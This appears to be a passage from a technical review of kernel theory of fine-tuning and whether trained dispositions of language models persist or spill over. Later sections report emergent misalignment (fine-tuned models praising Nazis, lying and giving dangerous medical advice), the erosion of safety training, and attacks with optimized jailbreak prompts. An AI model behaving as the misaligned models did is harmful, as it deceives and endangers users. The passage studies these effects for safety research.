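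The results also complicate premise 5, that earlier training makes behaviour resist later training. If the results hold more widely, the last phase of pretraining can improve a model while making its features easier to disturb.

### The scale of the pretrained weights

The relative size of weights in different layers also affects whether fine-tuning reuses old features or learns new ones. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues analyse this in diagonal linear networks, where each input feature has its own first-layer weights and readout weights. Multiplying the two gives the feature's coefficient in the output. After pretraining, they set all the readout weights to a common size and make the output start at zero.

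If the network has more features than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the new data. Gradient descent converges to the set with the lowest total penalty, and Anguita and colleagues derive a formula for each feature's penalty. The penalty depends on the feature's coefficient after pretraining, the size of the weights before pretraining, the balance between the layers, and the size of the new readout weights.

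A penalty that grows with the square of a feature's coefficient favors a solution spread over many features, which is typical of lazy training, whereas one that grows in direct proportion to the coefficient favors a solution with few features, which is typical of rich training. The table applies the formula to features that need a coefficient of 3.16, in a network with very small weights before pretraining (an overall scale of 0.001). The third column gives the penalty for a new feature divided by the penalty for one that had the same coefficient after pretraining. The last column shows how fast the penalty for a pretrained feature grows, as a power of its coefficient.

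| Type of fine-tuning | Weights | New feature's relative cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, relies on pretraining | readout starts pretraining at zero | 26 | 1.96 |
| Rich, relies on pretraining | readout starts pretraining 4.4 times as large as the first layer | 4.5 | 1.43 |
| Rich, relies little on pretraining | readout starts pretraining 45 times as large | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| Lazy, relies little on pretraining | layers start equal, but new readout weights have size 10 | 1.06 | 2.00 |

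Fine-tuning is about equally lazy in the first and last rows, but the network strongly prefers its pretrained features in the first and has almost no preference for them in the last. Lazy fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee that a network uses what it learned earlier. Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network cannot have both the strongest possible preference for pretrained features and the strongest possible preference for few features.

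They tested the theory on ResNet-18, pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with 50 random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while larger weights throughout the network reduced it. Shrinking the readout before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. With these changes, the last layer's features took up fewer dimensions than before, nearly all of which the network had already used, as expected of rich fine-tuning that relies on pretraining.

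Smaller early layers also helped in fine-tuning on house numbers from the SVHN dataset and, somewhat less, with the Adam optimizer. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, smaller initial embeddings generally improved accuracy after fine-tuning. However, individual settings did not always rank in the same order, and the experiments did not control how many features the tasks shared.

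Anguita and colleagues reset the output to zero, so their theory describes which old features a network uses for a new task, but not whether the network keeps its old behaviour.

### When the new task differs from the old one

Lazy fine-tuning works well when the new task needs features that the model already has. Lauditi and colleagues give an exact result for a linear network with unlimited pretraining data. Pretraining multiplies the kernel's strength in the direction of the first task by √(1 + γ₁²) and leaves the other directions unchanged. At γ₁ = 1 the increase is 41%, the same as in the two-layer example with a single input.

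Their formula for the test error shows how much this helps. The table assumes γ₁ = 10, half as many fine-tuning examples as input dimensions, and features that stay fixed during fine-tuning. An alignment of 1 means the two tasks are the same, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The last column shows the limit of extremely rich pretraining, where the features keep only the direction of the first task.

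| Alignment of the tasks | Error without pretraining | Error with γ₁ = 10 | Error in the extreme limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the extreme limit, more fine-tuning data does not help if the features stay fixed. To learn the rest of the task, the network has to change its features and so leave the lazy regime. Gradient descent may be slow to make that change.

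Nguyen and colleagues observed such a delay in networks pretrained on handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. They then trained the networks further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the starting kernel matched the labels of the rare digits, the longer the networks took to learn them, and the fewer weights changed. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as lazy training that eventually gives way to feature learning. When they trained mainly on rare digits for a long time, the loss on common digits rose steadily.

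GRPO itself can contribute to such delays. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers receive the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the group doesn't change the weights except through any separate penalty.

The model from the previous section complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, so supervised fine-tuning on compliant answers starts with a residual of about 0.99 on every example. If reinforcement learning instead rewards compliance using groups of eight answers, only about 8% of the groups contain a compliant answer at first, and the rest don't change the model. When a compliant answer does appear, it is strongly reinforced because its reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average. A disposition could therefore seem durable early in reinforcement learning only because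 the model has rarely produced the alternative.

### Which post-training stages stay close to linear

For current language models, the evidence that fine-tuning stays nearly linear is stronger for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues found a large difference between the two in the comparison described in the previous section. Other measurements are too limited to establish that the kernel hardly changes in either case, though they seem to show it.

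*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a language model changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the starting kernel above 0.99. If a kernel doubled in size without changing direction, the outputs would change as if the learning rate had doubled, so the starting kernel would still be a good guide to how training on one example affects others.

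When the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is 0.99, the part of the new kernel orthogonal to the old one is still about 14% of the new kernel's size. The measure can also be insensitive when one pattern dominates the kernel. For example, among the three largest patterns that Jacot and colleagues reported for handwritten digits, the first has a far larger eigenvalue than the other two. If a kernel contained only these three patterns, removing the second and third entirely would leave a cosine similarity of 0.9996. The kernel's direction can therefore stay stable while its smaller patterns change greatly, and those patterns may matter for rare behaviour.

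Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied another kind of linearity, in how weights change over training time. They recorded weights at several points during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and fitted a straight line to each weight. In their main experiment, the fit explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. It typically explained about 80%, compared with about 40% for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also followed nearly straight lines. The pattern held across 13 settings, including models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

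Weights can move in a straight line at constant speed even when a model is not lazy. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, and both rise from 1 to 2 at the same constant speed. The output rises from 1 to 4, while the linearized model predicts 3. Conversely, the weights of a lazy model trained on squared error slow down as the residuals shrink. If a single pattern of residuals dominates, the weights cover 63% of their total distance in the first time constant and 23% in the second.

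Straight paths in both weights and log-probabilities are more informative, because the outputs are then roughly linear in the weights along the training path. This fits with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that linearized models closely match models trained by reinforcement learning.

Small updates do not seem to be the main reason for the straight paths. Wang and colleagues found straight paths even among weights that changed by more than 5%. Raising the learning rate tenfold, to 10⁻⁵, made training less stable and reduced accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 30%, but the paths stayed straight. They were also straight in a model trained with SGD instead of AdamW, and in one trained without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

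Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the reward. A correct final answer rewards every token that led to it, including mistakes the model later corrected. Over many examples, much of this noise cancels out, leaving a steady push toward patterns common in successful answers. They prove that the updates keep nearly the same direction under GRPO, but the proof assumes lazy training, so it cannot show that training is lazy.

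Reinforcement learning can eventually move a model far from its base model. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with language models, training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Concentrating on hard problems did more to expand the range of problems the models could solve, but after long training they began to lose the ability to solve easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably happened because the models had moved far from their original representations.

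## Fixed features are not the same as training only the readout

Premise 3 is that lazy training leaves the representation alone and only adjusts a readout. The theory supports this if the representation means the network's tangent features, which have an entry for every weight in every layer. A lazy network is linear in these features, so training it amounts to fitting a linear readout on them. But the argument about durable behaviour depends on the readout being fitted on the hidden features, as it is when only the last layer is trained, because only then would everything below that layer stay exactly as pretraining left it.

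### Each layer's share of the kernel

The kernel is an inner product of two lists with one entry per weight, so we can add up the terms layer by layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, write the result for a deep network as

K(x, x′) = Φ₀G₁ + Φ₁G₂ + … + Φ_L

Each term belongs to one layer of weights. The factor Φ measures how similar the activations entering that layer are for the inputs x and x′. The factor G does the same for the gradients of the network's output with respect to what the layer computes. For the last layer, G equals 1, so the term is just Φ_L, the similarity of the hidden features. If only the last layer trains, Φ_L is the whole kernel.

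When all layers train, the other terms do not vanish as the network widens. Jacot and colleagues note that each hidden unit's activation changes less in a wider layer, but that the combined changes are large enough for the lower layers to learn. Their formula for the infinite-width kernel implies that all layers contribute equally to K(x, x) at the start of training if ReLU units are scaled so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. The last layer's share is then a half in a network with two layers of weights and a tenth in a network with ten.

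The two kinds of training also lead to different functions. Suppose a wide two-layer ReLU network takes one small training step on a single input. The table shows how much the output changes on a second input of equal length, as a fraction of the change on the first, calculated with the same formula.

| Angle between the inputs | Only the last layer trains | Both layers train |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
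| 60° | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 120° | 0.11 | −0.03 |

At 120 degrees, the output on the second input rises if only the last layer trains and falls slightly if both do.

### Half the change comes from weights that barely move

Lewkowycz and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network with the multiplier 1/√n. Its kernel is about 2, and the readout weights and hidden weights contribute about 1 each. So when training raises the output from 0 to 1, half of the increase comes from the hidden weights, even though at a width of 10,000 each of them changes by only about half a percent of a typical weight.

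We can check this by restoring the original readout after training. The output falls to 0.5, because the changes to the hidden weights still contribute their half. If training had changed only the readout, the output would return to 0.

Researchers often use a linear probe to check whether a representation has changed. The probe is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, fitted to predict some property of the input. In this network, what a probe detects depends on its direction. At a width of 10,000, the hidden activations form a vector of Euclidean length 100, and training moves it by 0.5. The movement is along the readout weights, because gradient descent changes each wᵢ in proportion to aᵢ. A probe with random weights is nearly perpendicular to this direction and misses almost all of the movement, while a probe that points along the readout weights detects all of it. Both probes in the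 table have length 1, and a random one typically reads about 1 before training.

| Width n | Cosine similarity of the hidden vector before and after | Change in a random probe's reading | Change in the reading of a probe along the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.99999 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The claim that representations stay in place in a wide lazy network can therefore mean that each unit's activation hardly changes, that inputs remain as similar to each other as before, and that most probes chosen without regard to the readout still give the same readings. But the linear function of the hidden features that produces the model's output does change in value, and it matters most for behaviour. The hidden layers can therefore contribute half of the change in output, or more in a deeper network, even though their activations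 barely change.

### Tangent features in pretrained image networks

Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, froze a pretrained image network and fitted two linear classifiers, one to its hidden features and the other to the hidden features plus the tangent features of the top convolutional layer or block. They also fine-tuned those top layers in the ordinary way. The scores are accuracy for CIFAR-10 and mean average precision for VOC07, a set of photographs labelled with the objects in them.

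| Pretraining | New task | Hidden features only | Hidden and tangent features | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model of CIFAR-10, without labels | CIFAR-10 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| Jigsaw puzzles made from ImageNet photographs | VOC07 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet classification | VOC07 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 84.1 |

On CIFAR-10, adding tangent features to a last-layer readout achieved 86% of the improvement that fine-tuning did. The extra trainable weights do not explain this gain, since tangent features from a network with random weights brought no improvement. So fine-tuning can be nearly linear in the weights even when it clearly differs from training only the last layer.

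When the network was pretrained on jigsaw puzzles, the tangent features achieved only 39% of the improvement. Mu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to how much solving puzzles differs from recognizing objects. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning has to leave the lazy regime when a task needs features the model lacks.

### How full fine-tuning can distort good features

Linear probing as a training method means fitting a new last layer on frozen features. If full fine-tuning only adjusted the last layer, the two methods would give about the same results. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show why they can differ, using two-layer linear networks. A small example contains the main idea:

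f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The input has two coordinates, and the correct output is their sum. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals this sum. The new readout weight v starts at 0, and the only training input is (1, 0), with target 1. Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the output correct on every input.

Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together and stops at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27, whose product is 1. But b₂ stays at 1, because the training input's second coordinate is 0. The network is now correct on (1, 0) but returns 0.79 instead of 1 on (0, 1). The feature has changed only in the direction of the training input, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. If v had started at 1, the residual would have been zero and training would have changed nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the readout first and then the whole network.

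Their theorem gives a lower bound on fine-tuning's error on inputs outside the span of the training data. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. It also assumes very small steps, so lowering the learning rate does not avoid it either. Lazy training does not rule out distortion. Working within the kernel regime, Tomihari and Sato derive a central step of the proof, that features stay the same on inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs.

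Kumar and colleagues then tested the three methods on deep image networks. They trained on six datasets and tested on new images of the same kind and on ten shifted test sets, such as photographs and paintings for a network fine-tuned on sketches. They tuned each method's settings on images of the same kind as the training data. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Method | Same kind of images | Shifted images |
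|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions closely resemble the training data. The gap was largest after training on sketches, where linear probing reached 79.7% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 55.5%. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

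They also measured how far the hidden features moved on a dataset of animals. Full fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on images like those in training and by 0.0167 on shifted ones. The theory predicts less movement on shifted images, but the difference was small, with their features still moving 89% as far. Training the readout first gives stronger support, because it reduced the movement on both kinds of images to about a seventeenth and gave the best accuracy.

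These results concern fine-tuning with a new readout that starts out wrong. A language model usually keeps its pretrained readout, so this kind of distortion may be smaller. In the RoBERTa kernel experiments described earlier, when Malladi and colleagues put a new classifier on the model, they avoided the problem by training the classifier on frozen features before fine-tuning the rest.

### The size of the readout

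Tomihari and Sato looked for another reason why training the readout first protects the features. They split a classifier's kernel into a part from the readout weights and a part from all the layers below. The readout's part depends only on the hidden features, while the lower layers' part grows with the square of the readout's size. The distance the features move in a step grows only in proportion to the readout's size. With a larger readout, the features therefore need to move less for the lower layers to change the output by the same amount.

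For example, suppose we multiply the two-layer linear network's starting readout weights by c and again train a wide version until the output has risen by 1. The hidden weights then account for c²/(1 + c²) of the rise, and the hidden vector moves a distance of c/(1 + c²).

| Readout size c | Share of the output change from the hidden weights | Distance the hidden vector moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.10 |
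| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.10 |

The hidden features move equally far in the top and bottom rows, but changes to the hidden weights produce almost none of the new behaviour in one row and almost all of it in the other. We therefore cannot tell which layers produced the new behaviour just by measuring how far the features move.

Tomihari and Sato found a similar pattern in RoBERTa-base. The table gives their results for CB, a small test of whether a text supports a statement. The shares are calculated from the kernel at the start of fine-tuning, and the distances are between the features before and after fine-tuning.

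| Method | Readout size at the start | Share from the layers below the readout | Distance the features moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.95 | 20% | 22.1 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 24.8 | 100% | 12.0 |

Linear probing enlarged the readout 26-fold because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores for the correct classes grow. During the fine-tuning that followed, the features moved about half as far as they did without probing, even though the layers below the readout produced nearly all of the initial change in output. Probing first therefore preserved the features better, although the fine-tuning after it was further from training only the readout.

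Part of the reduction in movement comes from the smaller residual after linear probing. To isolate the effect of the readout's size, Tomihari and Sato rescaled the readout before fine-tuning on another task and found that larger readouts almost always led to smaller feature changes. The initial shares are less informative about a whole training run. For example, the initial kernel clearly did not describe the rest of a LoRA run on CB without linear probing, where the lower layers' share started at only 0.04% but the features ended up moving 19.2.

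### Reused and rewritten mechanisms in language models

Interpretability researchers approach the same question by identifying circuits, which are sets of model parts that together produce a behaviour, such as several attention heads and the connections between them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, summarizes earlier studies as suggesting that fine-tuning mainly makes shallow edits to existing representations and circuits. It adds that training against harmful answers may therefore be easy to undo.

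An edit can be shallow and still change layers before the last one. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) studied a task in which a model must identify who receives something in a sentence. Fine-tuning on the task strengthened the mechanisms the model already used for it. Fine-tuning on corrupted data disrupted what particular attention heads did, and the model relearned the task when trained on correct data again.

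The layer formula may help explain why reuse is common. If the output does not depend on a component, the gradient with respect to that component's incoming weights is zero, so a training step does not change them. Nearly linear training therefore relies mostly on components that already affect the output, whichever layer they are in.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tests the last-layer account more directly. The study pretrained small models on two copying tasks, then trained them to refuse one of the two. To find what caused refusals, it inserted the activations of single components from a run on the refused task into a run on the permitted one. Refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for copying after pretraining, not on a selective change to the readout. In models pretrained on a balanced mixture of the tasks, this reliance on the copying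 components seems to have caused them to refuse the permitted task as well.

Reuse may be less common when a model starts out poor at a task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that earlier studies found mostly strengthened mechanisms because they chose tasks the models could already do. On tasks where fine-tuning clearly improved performance, it found new circuits, which differed from the old ones more in the connections between components than in the components themselves. We would expect this contrast from the small-residual account of lazy training, though the study did not measure residuals or kernels.

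The training method also matters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal circuits in three base models of 8 to 9 billion weights after different kinds of post-training, including imitation of example answers with and without explicit reasoning, and treats the method as determining the circuit. A general claim that fine-tuning reuses mechanisms should therefore specify both the task and the training method.

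Probes give the most encouraging evidence for stable representations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests included alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models fine-tuned from the same base: the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 examples produced with the help of a stronger reasoning model.

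The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is possible because a probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector. The result shows that information about harmful requests stayed available along the probes' weight vectors, but it doesn't show that the representation as a whole stayed fixed. On other test data, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so part of the information that stayed available was about whether a request sounded harmful. Tsatsos did not measure whether the models refused the requests.

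A model can also stop a behaviour while keeping the representation behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways of expressing each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these expressions. The models soon almost stopped producing the other half. But when one of the omitted expressions appeared in the context, the models still represented it like its permitted synonyms and used it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

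The two changes seem to have different causes. With a third of the learning rate, the behaviour took about three times as long to disappear, as expected if the weights move steadily in one direction. The representation took about nine times as long, which fits random weight movements that partly cancel out. This is compatible with earlier results showing that hidden features rotate fastest in the first steps of fine-tuning, because features can rotate while synonyms keep similar representations.

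Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a transformer pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped producing French text well before step 100, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that step. When they put French text back into the training data before step 100, the model recovered French immediately. In larger models trained on code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the output changed before the representation deteriorated only in some cases.

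Intact representations do not prove that the early phase of these experiments was readout training, although it looks like it. The wide two-layer network also showed a similarity close to 1 when half of its output change came from the hidden weights. Intact representations do not prove that training was lazy either. In the grammar experiments, the linearized model matched the real model's timing only for the simplest rules, which relate neighbouring tokens, even though the representations of the more complex rules were just as intact.

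Luo and colleagues also added a pull toward the pretrained weights, similar to the penalty described in the previous section. It slowed the loss of the representation and could prevent it, but the models still stopped producing the deleted expressions just as quickly as without it.

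## How small weight changes can alter behaviour on other inputs

Premise 4 is that a model keeps its dispositions if its representation stays the same. Dispositions show in a model's outputs, so the premise depends on how fine-tuning affects its outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning set. In the lazy regime, the kernel determines these effects exactly.

### The change on an untargeted input

Once a network with a fixed kernel has fitted its fine-tuning data, its output on any other input z has changed by

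Δf(z) = K(z, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ r

The earlier kernel regression formula adds this term to the starting output. Here X denotes the training inputs, r their starting residuals, and K(z, X) the kernel values between z and each training input.

Suppose fine-tuning on a single input x raises the output there by 5. If K(x, x) = 1 and K(z, x) = 0.6, the output on another input z rises by 0.6 × 5 = 3. If K(z, x) = 0, the output on z doesn't change, and if K(z, x) = −0.2, it falls by 1.

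Width does not appear in this calculation. A wider network spreads the same movement over more weights, but the output on z still rises by 3. Greater width also does not push the value of 0.6 towards zero, because under the NTK parametrization the kernel approaches a fixed function as the network widens.

Premise 4 therefore does not follow from laziness. In a wide lazy network, each hidden feature of z barely changes, yet the output on z changes by three fifths as much as the output on x. Laziness alone does not determine whether fine-tuning preserves or erases a disposition. That depends on the kernel values between the fine-tuning inputs and the inputs on which the disposition shows.

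Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. Gradients are not random, so a real update can overlap more with the directions safety depends on than a random one would. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates the random case as a baseline. If safety depends on 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update has only about a millionth of its squared length in them, because random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular.

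One reason to expect substantial overlap for dispositions such as honesty is that developers can train them on only a small fraction of the inputs a model will receive. Training on those inputs has to change behaviour on the rest. The ordinary kernel is symmetric, and in a lazy network it is also fixed, so if training on x made the model more honest on z, later training in the opposite direction on x would make it less honest on z.

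### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues proved that spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions, without assuming infinite width. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in output over a set of inputs that fine-tuning did not target, called the evaluation population.

Their central quantity is the tangent-space overlap, γ. The tangent features of the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions in weight space, called the fine-tuning tangent space. To first order, moving the weights a distance of 1 in any of these directions changes the outputs on the evaluation population by some typical (root-mean-square) amount. The overlap γ is at most the smallest such amount. The theorem then states

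spillover ≥ c × (γR/σ)²

where R is the size of the starting residuals, σ is the most that a unit movement of the weights can change the outputs on the training set, and c is a constant. In the example above, with z as the whole evaluation population, γ = 0.6, R = 5 and σ = 1, so the squared term is 9. The actual spillover is half of 3², or 4.5.

The proof first shows that the weights must move a distance of at least R/(2σ) for training to remove the residuals. Gradient descent moves them along combinations of the training examples' tangent features. These features hardly change in the lazy regime, so almost all of the movement stays in the fine-tuning tangent space, where each unit of distance changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ. The errors in this argument are of order R², so they are negligible if the residuals are small enough. Theorists usually use the small movement of lazy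 training to prove that it converges, but here it also means that gradient descent cannot avoid the directions that cause spillover.

This also explains why a penalty on weight movement may not help, since it shortens the movement without necessarily changing its direction. In the example, with a penalty of strength 0.25, the output on x rises by 4 instead of 5, and the output on z by 2.4 instead of 3. The ratio is still 0.6, so the penalty reduces spillover only by making fine-tuning less effective.

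The bound gets weaker as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect. Suppose we add a second training input whose tangent features are perpendicular to those of both x and z. Moving the weights along the new input's features does not change the output on z, so γ falls to 0. The theorem then no longer guarantees any change in the output on z, although that output still rises by 3.

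The theorem also assumes squared loss and residuals small enough for lazy training, and the smaller the overlap, the smaller the residuals must be. Fine-tuning against a firmly established disposition starts with a large residual, so the theorem may not apply. Spillover would then not be guaranteed, but the disposition would not be any safer.

### Spillover in small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression, two-layer ReLU networks and a model with one attention layer. They pretrained each model on 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B. They then relabelled a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

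In one set of experiments, the inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared from zero to six directions. As the number of shared directions increased from zero to six, the average squared change on B after fine-tuning on 32 examples rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The tangent-space overlap, computed from the pretrained models, rose along with it. A penalty on weight movement made the attention model's weights move much less, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

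In another set, A and B had the same average input, but the inputs from B varied more widely, which put them further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover increased with distance, so being far from the fine-tuning examples does not protect an input. This result does not fully separate distance from other causes, because inputs that vary more widely are also larger, and in a linear model the same weight change has a greater effect on a larger input.

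These experiments support the proposed mechanism in models small enough to study in detail. They did not include language models, and Awasthi and colleagues say a more detailed study is needed to confirm the explanation for language models.

### Overlap that cancels at the start

An output that doesn't change in the first training step can still change later. Suppose two training inputs each have a residual of 1, and their kernel value with each other is 0. Their kernel values with another input z are 0.5 and −0.5, so their effects on z's output cancel at first. But if their kernel values with themselves are 1 and 4, the network fits the second input four times as fast as the first. Once the second is fitted, only the first still affects z's output, which ends up 0.375 higher than it started. In a lazy network, z's output is certain to stay the same only if z has a kernel value of 0 with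 every training input.

Springer and colleagues generalise this point with a theory in which safety depends on a small set of directions in weight space. The fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component along these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path of the weights into them. If this happens at a steady rate, the distance moved along them grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of alignment grows at least as fast as the fourth power. Doubling a short training run would then multiply the loss of alignment by about 16.

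Springer and colleagues conclude that keeping only the first gradient away from safety-related directions is not enough. The theorem assumes that the curvature has this effect, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular fine-tuning run damages safety in this way.

### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known example of spillover in language models is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

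The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models they tested. By the last checkpoint before they became misaligned, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average.

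The change in behaviour also depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers and asked the eight questions both unchanged and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
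|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on these examples, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

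"Weird generalization" is a related effect that does not require harmful training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The model adopted a 19th-century persona on other subjects too. The effect was much weaker in open models.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) strengthened this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, answered with the old names. When Michael then asked about other things, 8.1% of the answers showed the persona. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, to the training data raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

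Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and the kernel formula gives the same result in a small example. Suppose the bird question contributes a feature of size 3 and the name Michael contributes a feature of size 1. The training example with an old bird name contains both features, and its output must change by 1. Its kernel value with itself is 3² + 1² = 10, and its kernel value with a new prompt that contains only the name is 1² = 1. The output on the new prompt therefore changes by 1/10 = 0.1.

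If we add a clean example that contains only the bird question and requires no change, the output on the new prompt changes by 1, ten times as much as before. This happens even though the kernel value between the clean example and the new prompt is 0, because fitting both training examples requires the entire change to come from the name. Harmless data can therefore increase spillover, which cannot be predicted from the overlap between single pairs of inputs alone.

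### Does kernel overlap explain these cases?

Awasthi and colleagues offer tangent-space overlap as a plausible explanation for both effects, but it is still a hypothesis. The results for fishing trips and Python strings are consistent with it, since prompts that resemble the training data should overlap more with that data in tangent space. However, almost any account of generalization would predict the same results.

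The late start of emergent misalignment is harder to explain. With a single training example and a fixed kernel, the output on z moves in step with the output on x. A delay could mean that the misaligned answers depend on patterns the model learns slowly, or that the kernel changes. Or the scores of harmful answers could rise from the start but take a while to get high enough for such answers to appear.

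In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models fine-tuned on insecure code. They measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 matching secure ones aligned with the gradients of the harmful answers each model later gave. The table shows how often a random insecure example scored higher on this measure than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

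| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In a lazy network, the kernel before fine-tuning determines how training on some inputs affects behaviour on others. But before fine-tuning, the insecure examples hardly stood out in Qwen and scored slightly lower than the secure ones in Mistral. The link became clear only after fine-tuning, and mainly in Mistral. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the kernel stays fixed, and suggests that fine-tuning created much of the overlap.

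The test is not decisive, because Reddy and colleagues used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of each model. They also ranked the examples, but spillover depends on the size of the overlap. A small average difference, such as the one in Qwen before fine-tuning, could add up over 6,000 examples.

Gradients computed in advance were more useful for ordinary fine-tuning data. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients with a small model that they had not fine-tuned. From Tülu 3, a dataset of 939,343 examples, they removed the 20% whose gradients aligned most with those of unsafe answers. They then trained three other models on the rest and attacked them with automatically optimized prompts. The attacks' success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When they instead removed examples that another language model selected based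 on their text, the rates were 47.3% for Qwen, 39% for Llama and 46% for Olmo.

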